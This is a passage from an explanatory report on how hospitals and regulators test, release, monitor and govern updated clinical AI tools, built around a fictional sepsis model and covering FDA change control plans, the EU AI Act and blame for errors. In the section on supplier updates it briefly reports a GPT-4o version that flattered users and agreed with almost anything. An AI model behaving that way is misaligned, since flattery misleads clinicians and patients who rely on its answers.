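| 2. Test both versions on the same patients, from whom no version has learned | A statistician who did not build the tool | No gain beyond chance, or sensitivity two points below the best earlier version |
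| 3. Compare subgroups, and list the cases where the versions disagree | The doctor who leads the sepsis group | Sensitivity more than five points lower in any group |
| 4. Run the candidate in shadow mode for two months | The head of clinical computing | More missing inputs than in the test, or 20% more alerts than forecast |
| 5. Release it on two wards for a month | The wards' senior nurse and doctor | Slower treatment, or serious harm to which the new version contributed |
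| 6. Widen the release, or roll back | The medical director | Any of these limits, at any later time |

The second step often goes wrong because makers use the same data to choose a candidate and to judge it. A maker who trains 20 candidates and keeps the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured the effect on five collections of datasets. Of the updates that scored higher than the current model on validation data, between 12.5% and 25.6% were no better, or were worse, on data that had been set aside from the start. The share was 38% to 64% among updates that had gained half a point or less, and at most 4% among those that had gained more than two points.

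Sunaryono's remedy splits the labelled cases into three parts, chooses the update on two of them, tests it on the third, and repeats this with the parts rotated. It then resamples the results thousands of times to estimate how small the true gain might be, and accepts the update only if that low estimate exceeds a fixed margin. The share of false improvements among accepted updates fell to 1.7% or less. Such a strict rule presumably also rejects some real improvements, but a hospital loses little by waiting for a larger one.

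The third step needs its own signature because an overall gain can hide a large loss. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* simulated adding laboratory results to an emergency-department model that lists the 20% of patients at highest risk. With the results added, the list included 38.4% of the patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. Among patients who had no results yet, it included 4.2% of those later admitted, compared with 18.8%. Records from a second hospital showed nearly the same loss. Much of the loss arose because the model had learned that untested patients are usually less ill, which is true on average but dangerous for an ill patient whom nobody has tested.

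A separate threshold gave untested patients their former share of the list, which restored their figure to 18.7% and left the overall figure at 38.1%. Even then, the list caught 11.7% of untested Black patients who needed admission, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining, so subgroups need to be checked again after a fix.

### Why a better average can harm the team

Suppose model 3.1 is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and model 3.2 is right on 920. The new model corrects 60 old errors but makes 40 new ones, mostly in patients who take beta-blockers, drugs that keep the pulse slow even in sepsis. Clinicians have learned to trust the tool for these patients and to check it where it used to fail. Say they catch 70% of its errors where they check it and 10% where they trust it, and never change a correct answer to a wrong one.

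| | Tool's errors | Errors clinicians catch | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3.1 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Model 3.2, before clinicians adjust | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| Model 3.2, once they also check patients on beta-blockers | 80 | 56 | 24 |

Although the new version makes 20 fewer errors than the old one, the team makes 18 more, because clinicians catch 28 of the 40 old errors that remain but only four of the 40 new ones (second row). Once clinicians know where the new errors are, the team makes fewer errors than it did with the old version.

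*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual measure of this problem, the compatibility score. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, here 860 of 900, or 96%. The score would be the same whether or not clinicians were checking the other 40 cases, which the new version gets wrong.

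The same researchers paid online workers to sort boxes with an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time and failed on a recognisable kind of box, such as blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85% for some workers. Those whose update introduced errors on other kinds of box did worse than workers who had no update, because they had to relearn where the assistant failed. Sorting boxes is very different from medicine, but these workers found out after every box whether the assistant had been right. A nurse who hears about a missed case of sepsis once a month will adjust much more slowly.

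Developers can train a new model to avoid new errors. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles and Denton, 2023) adapts the score to tools that rank patients by risk. This version takes the pairs of patients that the old model ordered correctly and counts how many the new model also orders correctly. Training for this measure raised it by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) without reducing the model's accuracy. But in the emergency-department simulations, this kind of training raised the share of untested patients caught from 4.2% to only 11.3%.

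The hospital can also directly measure how the new version affects the team. In only 100 of the 1,000 cases is one version right and the other wrong. Nurses and doctors who know model 3.1 could judge those 100 cases, mixed with 100 others so that errors do not seem unusually common. For each clinician, the software would show model 3.1's output on a random half of the cases and model 3.2's on the rest. If clinicians do worse with model 3.2, the hospital should delay the release, however well the model scores on its own.

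In this example, the subgroup check would already have stopped the release because the new errors are concentrated in patients taking beta-blockers. The maker could retrain the model, or the hospital could set a lower threshold for these patients and start again from the first step.

### Shadow mode and the first wards

In the fourth step, the corrected model 3.2 runs in shadow mode, with its output hidden, while model 3.1 continues to raise alerts. This can reveal problems that are not visible in stored records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the tool an hour after its timestamp. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, shadow mode can test speed, technical reliability and accuracy on incoming cases, but cannot show whether a tool saves work or changes decisions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds checks across patient groups and tests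 with deliberately difficult inputs. *The silent trial* points out that the clinic also has to see enough patients for the results to be meaningful.

An NHS trust used the method for a tool that flags abnormal chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hiding the output allowed the trust to approve the project as a service evaluation. Staff then used the findings to choose the tool's settings and prepare its formal safety case. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes how a tool at the Montreal Heart Institute, which estimates the heart's pumping strength from angiograms, moved from silent evaluation to clinical display and then to monitored use.

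A tool already in use can also contaminate the data used to test its replacement. Model 3.1's alerts prompt blood tests, but patients flagged only by model 3.2 may get none, so model 3.2's correct alerts can look false. Reviewers should therefore assess every patient on whom the versions disagree, plus a sample of the rest.

The two-ward release will include too few sepsis cases to measure sensitivity, about five a month if the wards admit 100 patients between them. A month is still enough to count alerts per shift, measure the time from alert to antibiotics, and find out what annoys the nurses. A single missed case should prompt a review, not an automatic rollback, because model 3.1 missed cases too.

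Model 3.1 should keep running silently during this period so that the hospital can compare the two versions on the same patients and switch back to 3.1 within minutes.

### What to tell clinicians

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot explain why a new version gives a different answer from the old one on the same input. A doctor who sees two similar patients, one before an update and one after, may get conflicting advice and have no way to tell which to believe. The same can happen to a doctor who works at two hospitals that use different versions.

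Hatherley discusses "update cards" that tell users about changes in accuracy, training data, known weaknesses and biases, and whether the tool now diagnoses more or less readily. For the sepsis wards, a notice could be as short as this:

> Sepsis model 3.2 replaces 3.1 on Wards 5 and 6 on Monday. Expect about one more alert per ward each day. The new model is better at detecting sepsis in patients who become confused before they develop a fever. It is slightly worse for patients on beta-blockers. In testing, it missed 12 of 100 such patients with sepsis, while 3.1 missed 8. Do not rely on a low score in these patients. Please fill in the confusion field, because a blank can lower the score. Report problems to the sepsis nurse. We can restore 3.1 the same day.

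Hatherley doubts that such cards solve the problem, since they describe the model in general rather than explain one changed answer, add to clinicians' reading, and become impractical if the tool changes every other day. These are fair objections to a long technical card, but a notice of where to check more carefully can still recover much of the difference between the second and third rows of the error table. The limits of such a notice are also a reason to release new versions less often.

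### Slow decline through repeated approvals

No test can prove that two versions are equally good, so approval rules usually allow a new version to be worse than the last by a small margin. If that margin is one percentage point, ten approvals can lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%, even though every version passed. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several approval rules with a margin of five points. In one simulation, the maker kept submitting slightly worse versions. In the other, versions improved for a while, then alternately worsened and improved. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end of each simulation.

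| Rule for approving a new version | Versions slowly worsen | Versions improve, then vary |
|---|---|---|
| Never approve one | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with the original only | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing each candidate with a fixed original is the simplest way to prevent the slow decline. But once the tool has improved, this rule allows it to lose much of what it gained, about half in the second column. Comparing each candidate with every version approved so far did well in both simulations. This second rule also requires stronger evidence as the maker submits more candidates, because otherwise a bad version will eventually pass by luck.

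When every candidate was a large improvement, the rule gave a lower average sensitivity over the simulation (0.75) than the hospital would have got by approving every version immediately (0.79). The rule also depends on patients staying much the same. In a simulation where the versions' relative merits kept changing, it ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, when the original version would have scored 0.77. Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules used only in between.

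The sepsis tool's maker would need to keep every approved version working and run them all on data from recent patients whenever it proposes a new one. This gets harder as versions age, because an old version may need an input that hospitals no longer record.

### Monitoring after release

A tool can deteriorate even if nobody updates it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged tools at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One, which predicted sepsis, had an AUC of 0.80 in validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope (*b* in the recalibration formula) fell sooner, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69 over the same periods. The tool was therefore overstating differences in risk while still ranking patients nearly as well as before, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem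 late.

In Kopanitsa's study, confirmed sepsis diagnoses took between three and 14 days to appear in the records. Missing inputs and late data were visible immediately, and both became more common as calibration worsened. The study cannot establish that these problems caused the worsening, but they take little effort to monitor and can often be fixed.

Override rates were much less informative, showing no clear association with calibration in either of the two tools that recorded them. One reason is that clinicians can only override alerts that appear. If the sepsis tool's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, the additional missed patients trigger no alerts, so there is nothing to override. A steady override rate is therefore no evidence that the tool is working, though a sudden change is worth a phone call to the ward.

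To measure sensitivity, the hospital needs confirmed cases, including patients for whom the tool raised no alert. The table shows how many confirmed cases it needs to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% in a single check, if it accepts a false alarm in no more than one check in 20.

| Confirmed sepsis cases | Missed cases that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 90% | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% |
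|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 56% |
| 70 | 12 or more | 4% | 77% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |

The hospital needs 70 to 80 sepsis cases for about an 80% chance of detecting a change in sensitivity. With 1,000 admissions a month, 50 of them with sepsis, collecting the cases would take about six weeks, and reviewing them would take more time. A ward with five cases a month would need more than a year, so single wards cannot monitor sensitivity by themselves.

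Checking every month also makes false alarms more likely over time. If each check has a 4% chance of a false alarm, a tool that has not changed has a 39% chance of setting off at least one in a year. A control chart deals with this by plotting the number of missed cases each month against limits that chance alone rarely crosses. With 50 cases a month and a sensitivity of 90%, the hospital expects five missed cases, and the usual limit of three standard deviations above that puts the alarm at 12. A false alarm would then occur about once in 26 years. But if sensitivity fell to 80%, the alarm would go off in only 29% of months.

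A cumulative chart shows a small, lasting fall sooner. The hospital expects five missed cases a month at 90% and ten at 80%. It subtracts the midpoint, 7.5, from each month's count and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. If the tool misses nine, ten and 11 cases in successive months, the total goes from 1.5 to 4 and then to 7.5. An alarm set at 6 would go off in the third month, although no single month's count reached 12.

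When an alarm signals a fall in performance, the hospital should look for the cause before rolling back to the old version. It should check whether an input has gone missing, whether the mix of patients has changed, and whether the fall began with the new version. If a laboratory feed has failed, the old version will probably perform badly too.

### When the supplier changes the model

A hospital that uses a supplier's language model may get a new version without choosing one. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for changes in behaviour caused by updates the supplier has not announced. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, cites an early example from GPT-4. Between the March and June 2023 versions, accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% and results on medical licensing questions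 also shifted, while users saw the same product name. Those models are long out of date, and identifying prime numbers is not a clinical task.

An update can also change how the model responds to the person using it. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with almost anything. The fault never reached the programming interface that hospital software usually uses to call a model. If a similar fault did, it could increase content steering without changing accuracy on the record alone, so the hospital should repeat its steering test after every update.

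The hospital also cannot predict which answers an update will make worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared six pairs of older and newer open models and found that the newer ones failed on some questions the older ones had answered correctly. The older model's uncertainty was not enough to identify these questions, and no single warning sign worked across tasks. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, later models scored higher on average but varied so much that the researchers advise hospitals to freeze the version and retest before upgrading.

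If the supplier offers dated versions, the hospital can request one by its exact name and ask for notice before the supplier withdraws it. Otherwise, the hospital needs a way to detect changes from the model's answers. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* adapts the idea of control samples, which laboratories run through their machines to check that the readings have not changed. The hospital could send the model the same 100 cases every night, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and chart how many answers differ from those recorded at approval. As in the steering test, it should ask each question several times.

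Such a panel detects changes in the model but not in the patients. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends distinguishing the two kinds of change, since a supplier's update and a new laboratory analyser may need different checks. If the hospital rewrites the model's standing instructions, it has also created a new version and should run the panel before anyone uses it. Running an open model on the hospital's own computers avoids surprise updates, but the hospital then has to maintain the model.

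### What hospitals do in practice

Most hospitals do far less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI tools after installing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous way of detecting drift. Nearly half (47.4%) did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also found little testing of models on hospitals' own data. Makers often neglect monitoring too. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator included a plan for surveillance after release.

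For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on AI in healthcare. Nearly all knew that the performance of these tools declines, but most described checks that were occasional and improvised. A senior informatics doctor said that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then settled on reviewing each tool once a year. Another interviewee recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

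Owens and her co-authors blame unclear responsibility and a culture that rewards new tools over maintenance. They also suggest that institutions may prefer not to look for harm, because they are not always liable for harm they did not know about. The sample was small, and every interviewee did some academic research, so hospitals without research staff may well do worse.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) shows that better practice is possible. It describes a language-model agent inside a health record whose overseers combined controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking in one continuous system. Such examples are still rare. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only a few studies with strong evidence on live monitoring, mostly from rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

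*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and stability while hospitals monitor safety in the workflow, including changes in how clinicians use the tool as they get used to it. For the sepsis tool, the maker would compare versions across hospitals and report any fall in accuracy. The hospital would give one person paid time to read the monthly chart and follow up on missing inputs. That person could also switch the wards back to the previous version without waiting for a committee.

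## Meeting the rules for a tool that changes, and settling who answers for its errors

Even if Model 3.2 passed all the fictional hospital's checks, its maker might not be allowed to sell it. Regulators judge a medical device on evidence about a particular version. In the US, a maker generally has to apply again before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That works for a locked tool updated every few years, but a tool that learns from clinicians no longer matches the tested version once it has learned something new. If each correction had to wait for a new application, it would reach patients slowly.

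Permission to sell a new version also doesn't settle who is responsible when it fails, particularly if the failure began with a clinician's correction at another hospital.

### Changes that the maker plans in advance

Congress added predetermined change control plans to US device law in December 2022. A maker submits the plan with its application, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises both, the maker can release the planned changes without applying again. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their impact. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for makers, explains that plans are optional.

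The sepsis tool's maker might write a plan like this one, with invented limits:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the model once a year on reviewed cases, using the same inputs, to reduce false alarms. Adjust *a* in the recalibration formula at each hospital every quarter |
| Method | Test on hospitals that supplied no training data. Release only if false alarms fall and sensitivity is no more than two points below the original and latest versions, and no more than five points below them in any patient group |
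| Impact | New errors may fall on patients whose pulse stays slow in sepsis. The group limit, a notice to the wards and a same-day return to the old version reduce this risk |

According to the FDA's earlier *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reviewers look for a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. If a change misses its targets and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. Under this approach, the maker would not have released the first version of model 3.2, whose new errors mostly affected patients taking beta-blockers.

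The FDA also asks makers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. This limits how much performance can gradually decline over repeated approvals, but a tool that has improved could still slip back towards its original performance. Comparing it with every earlier version, the rule that Feng, Emerson and Simon tested, would prevent most of that loss.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is similar to the sepsis tool. An intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin. A retrained model that meets those targets needs no new application. The corrected model 3.2 would fit a similar plan because it does the same job with the same inputs.

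In the example's second half, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. Doing so requires a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions of a future state. The sepsis tool's maker would also need a new application to claim that the tool identifies patients who will develop sepsis tomorrow. The model's parameters might be the same under either claim, but the new claim would change how nurses and doctors use the score.

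A maker may also need a new application for a planned change if it departs from the method in its plan. Suppose the plan requires two reviewers to agree on each diagnosis, but the maker runs short of reviewers and uses billing codes instead. In a similar example from the FDA, a maker of ventilator software had to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, and the FDA concludes that the maker would need a new application.

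### Automatic changes and changes at one hospital

The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves, but it treats them as more complex. It suggests that makers limit the range of automatic updates and recommends discussing them with the agency first.

Limits are easier to write for recalibration than for retraining. The plan could let the software change *a* by at most 0.3 per quarter, so that a stated risk of 15% could fall only to about 12% or rise only to about 19%. Retraining can change thousands of parameters, and no comparably simple limit exists for them because a small change in each can have a large effect on some patients. The continuous recalibration that Feng, Gossmann and colleagues designed would therefore suit such a plan better than unrestricted learning.

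A plan can also allow different changes at different sites. The maker has to explain which local conditions justify a change and how often updates will happen. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the hospitals concerned.

The maker's plan gives a hospital no authority to make changes of its own. If the maker has tested every threshold between 5% and 15% and the FDA has reviewed that range, the sepsis group is choosing among tested settings when it picks 10%. But if the group finds a way to set the threshold at 3%, it is relying on performance that nobody has measured.

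Hospitals can learn much about future changes before they buy. The FDA recommends that the labelling disclose the plan and, as changes arrive, describe them and the tool's current performance. It also suggests that makers consider whether users can decline an update, how the screen will show the version, and when to return to an earlier one. The hospital should get the answers in the contract, because it cannot stage a release if the maker can replace model 3.1 everywhere overnight.

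### Software outside device law

Some decision-support software needs neither approval nor a plan. Congress excluded it from the definition of a device in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. The law has four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic instruments.
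- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The January 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's treatment of software that gives a single recommendation, which was a device under the 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements in these cases, although the software may still legally be a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the revision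 "a bit confusing", because a specific diagnostic or treatment output still fails the third criterion under the guidance.

The sepsis tool would have difficulty meeting the fourth criterion, because a nurse who sees 18% cannot work out how the model produced that figure, and an urgent alert leaves little time to try. A language model that comments on a doctor's notes, lists several options and links each to its evidence is more likely to meet it. But if that model does fall outside device law, its maker can change it without FDA review, and the hospital's own testing becomes the main safeguard.

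### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Change control plans suit a tool with one output and a set target for that output. They suit a language model less well because it accepts any question and may answer the same one differently each time. In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not policy or draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

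The paper assesses risk on two axes. One is the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output, and the other is how independently the software acts. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity, which might look like this on the surgical ward:

| Level of activity | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Lists sepsis, pain and dehydration as possible causes, with the evidence for each |
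| Action-directing | Advises the doctor to start antibiotics now |
| Action-taking with a professional's supervision | Prepares the antibiotic order and sends it once the doctor approves |
| Fully autonomous | Orders the antibiotic itself |

A wrong answer about sepsis could be fatal at any of the four levels, so the difference in risk between them comes from how much chance the doctor has to catch the error. Two-way exchange complicates this, because a conversation can move from one level to another. For example, a doctor might ask what could explain a fast pulse, and six messages later the model might be recommending a dose. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA raises this problem. A maker who tested only the model's first answers would miss the riskier ones that come later.

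To review devices before sale, the agency is considering a competency assessment modelled on the training and licensing of clinicians. The maker would first run the device through standard tests of knowledge, analysis, communication and safe behaviour, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as shadow mode, acted consultations or a prospective study, depending on the risk. Lenz points out that this is close to the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the paper doesn't explain how to set the pass mark for a device whose outputs vary.

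Another weakness of the comparison with clinicians is that examining the model alone would miss content steering and the errors a team makes when clinicians trust the model in the wrong cases. To catch these, the assessment would have to include clinicians who are sometimes wrong.

The FDA suggests monitoring tools after sale by repeating the standard tests, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for drift. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has long had this option for other devices but has been reluctant to use it. That reluctance seems justified while makers and hospitals monitor so little, because tools could reach patients with weaker evidence and little more might be gathered afterwards.

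Suppliers' updates are also a problem because a device maker may not control the language model inside its product. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for the finished product, but asks how makers should detect changes in the underlying model. One idea is for the model's developer to voluntarily give the agency a confidential file that device makers can refer to.

### Disagreement over the discussion paper

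The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 and drew more than 500 comments. RAPS's *GenAI* describes competing views about the best approach. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that is not legally a device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools or discourage investment.

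The paper does not draw the boundary, which matters a great deal to makers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also points out that the FDA has not explained how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. A narrow boundary would spare makers of low-risk tools a lot of work. It would also leave more hospitals to judge language models without a regulator's review, which most are poorly equipped to do.

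Formal rules for generative AI may be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices that change in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later. Before then, it authorised the first change control plans as early as 2020, so makers learned from individual decisions what was acceptable. Covington expects generative AI could follow a similar path.

### Oversight and feedback loops in EU law

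In the European Union, AI in most medical devices must meet both device law and the AI Act. The AI Act classifies a device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only a narrow group of self-certified devices may avoid this classification.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The maker must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

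These are sensible requirements, but awareness is the weakest of them, because a language model's wrong suggestions misled even physicians with training in AI. A hospital could train every nurse, document the training, and still have oversight that rarely catches an error. Measuring how often staff correct the tool's mistakes on stored cases would better show whether the oversight works.

Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. These duties would cover an adaptive sepsis tool whose false alarms become false diagnoses in its training data.

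The wording seems not to cover two of the cases that matter most in practice. A locked tool does not learn in use, but its maker may retrain it each year on records the tool has shaped, with the same result. The article also refers to biased outputs, but the model that predicted septic shock contaminated its records through correct predictions. The AI Act's general rules on training data quality may fill some of this gap, but a maker who read only Article 15 could overlook both problems.

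The AI Act also has a counterpart to the US plan. Under Article 43, if the maker of a learning system specified a change at the first assessment, that change is not a substantial modification and needs no new assessment under the Act. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's duties. A hospital would risk this by rewriting a language model's instructions to make it recommend doses when its maker had tested it only for summarising notes.

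### When the EU duties begin

Most of these duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education.

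High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date get a grace period that generally lasts until their design changes significantly. This gives makers an incentive to leave their tools unchanged, because an unchanged sepsis tool can avoid the new duties for longer than one its maker improves, even if the unchanged tool has drifted.

Device manufacturers had asked for the AI requirements to be written into device law, so that they would have a single set of rules. The European Parliament supported this, but Taylor Wessing reports that the final agreement of May 2026 kept the two sets of rules in parallel. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise device law would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where most duties do not apply directly. Parliament and the Council would both have to agree to it, so manufacturers planning for 2028 cannot count on the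 change.

### The UK regulator's approach

The UK has no AI Act, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under general device law, whose rules for software it has been reforming piece by piece. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator jointly published principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and maintained throughout the device's life. The principles don't create a legal route to approval, so a maker can't assume that a plan authorised in the US exempts the same change from assessment in the UK.

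The MHRA has also used its AI Airlock test programme to work through difficult products with their makers before settling the rules. The first group of products included a service that monitors AI tools across several hospitals, which produces the kind of evidence that a changing tool needs. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

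NHS safety standards already require the maker and the hospital each to assess the risks of a health IT system, record how they control those risks, and name a qualified clinician responsible for the process. For a tool that changes, this is better than approval alone because the hospital has to reassess the risks on its own wards when a new version arrives, even if the maker has every permission it needs.

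### What clinician, hospital and maker control

Responsibility is easiest to assign when it follows control. For the sepsis tool, control is split three ways.

| | Can control | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and doctor | What they enter, how they examine the patient, whether they treat | The model, the threshold, the number of false alarms |
| Hospital | Whether to install a version, the threshold, staffing, training, monitoring | What the model learned from other hospitals |
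| Maker | Training data, labels, tests, warnings, planned changes | Whether the nurse has time to fill in the confusion field |

Within one case, this division works reasonably well. If the nurse records confusion in the wrong patient's chart, she has made an ordinary clinical error. If she records it correctly and the software drops the entry, the maker or whoever connected the systems is at fault.

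Across-case feedback changes the question of who is responsible for an error, because a clinician's correction can affect the care of someone else's patient. Suppose a nurse in one hospital wrongly marks an alert "not sepsis". The tool's maker uses her answer and 300 similar ones as training labels, and the next version gives a low score to a woman in another city, who dies. The nurse never met this woman, could not have known how the maker would use her answer, and was trying to look after her own patient.

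The maker and the second hospital each had a better chance than the clinician to prevent the death. The maker decided to treat clicks as diagnoses without checking them, and then tested the model. The second hospital chose to install it. Whoever turns a correction into a change should therefore answer for that change, so the maker should answer for retraining and the hospital for a new threshold. The clinician's duty is to report honestly what she saw.

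This division of responsibility also protects the data. A nurse who feared being sued over a patient they had never met would stop correcting the tool, or would choose the answer that was easiest to defend. Some clinicians have already edited AI-drafted notes to reduce their legal exposure, which shows how easily this can happen. A hospital can help by keeping corrections in a quality-improvement file, separate from staff appraisals, and by stating in its contract who reviews labels before anyone trains a model on them.

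### When a human check mainly absorbs blame

Clinicians can have less control over an AI tool in practice than they have on paper. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people close to an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

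Elish draws on accidents such as those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and on Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected when its speed readings failed, leaving the crew to fly the plane in conditions they had rarely practised. Public accounts of both accidents focused heavily on human error.

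The night nurse is exposed in the same way. Most of her alerts are false alarms, and she has other patients. If she dismisses an alert for a man who then dies of sepsis, the log shows her name, the time and her click, but not the earlier false alarms, the staffing that night, or the meeting where someone chose the alert threshold. The record that makes a two-way arrangement safe to learn from can also make it easy to blame the last person involved.

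Ben Green extended the argument to policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people often cannot do the checking these policies expect, so requiring human oversight can make a poor tool look acceptable and shift responsibility away from those who chose it. Green would require institutions to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool.

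One reply is that clinicians, unlike an operator watching a dial, have real control because they can examine the patient, order a test and ignore the score. Patients also reasonably want someone at the bedside who answers for the decision. This argument is persuasive when a doctor spends 20 minutes on a case, but less so when a clinician has to approve 60 AI-drafted messages in a morning.

A second reply is to accept Elish's diagnosis but repair the human role. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. That person may be a designer or a manager. For the sepsis tool, it could be the medical director who signs the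 release.

Elish's cases show that blame can shift in this way, but not how often it does in hospitals. A hospital can test its own arrangement with stored cases. If nurses working at normal speed catch only one in ten of the tool's errors, the hospital should not call their acknowledgement of alerts a safety check or use it as grounds for disciplining a nurse who misses the next error.

### What the liability studies suggest

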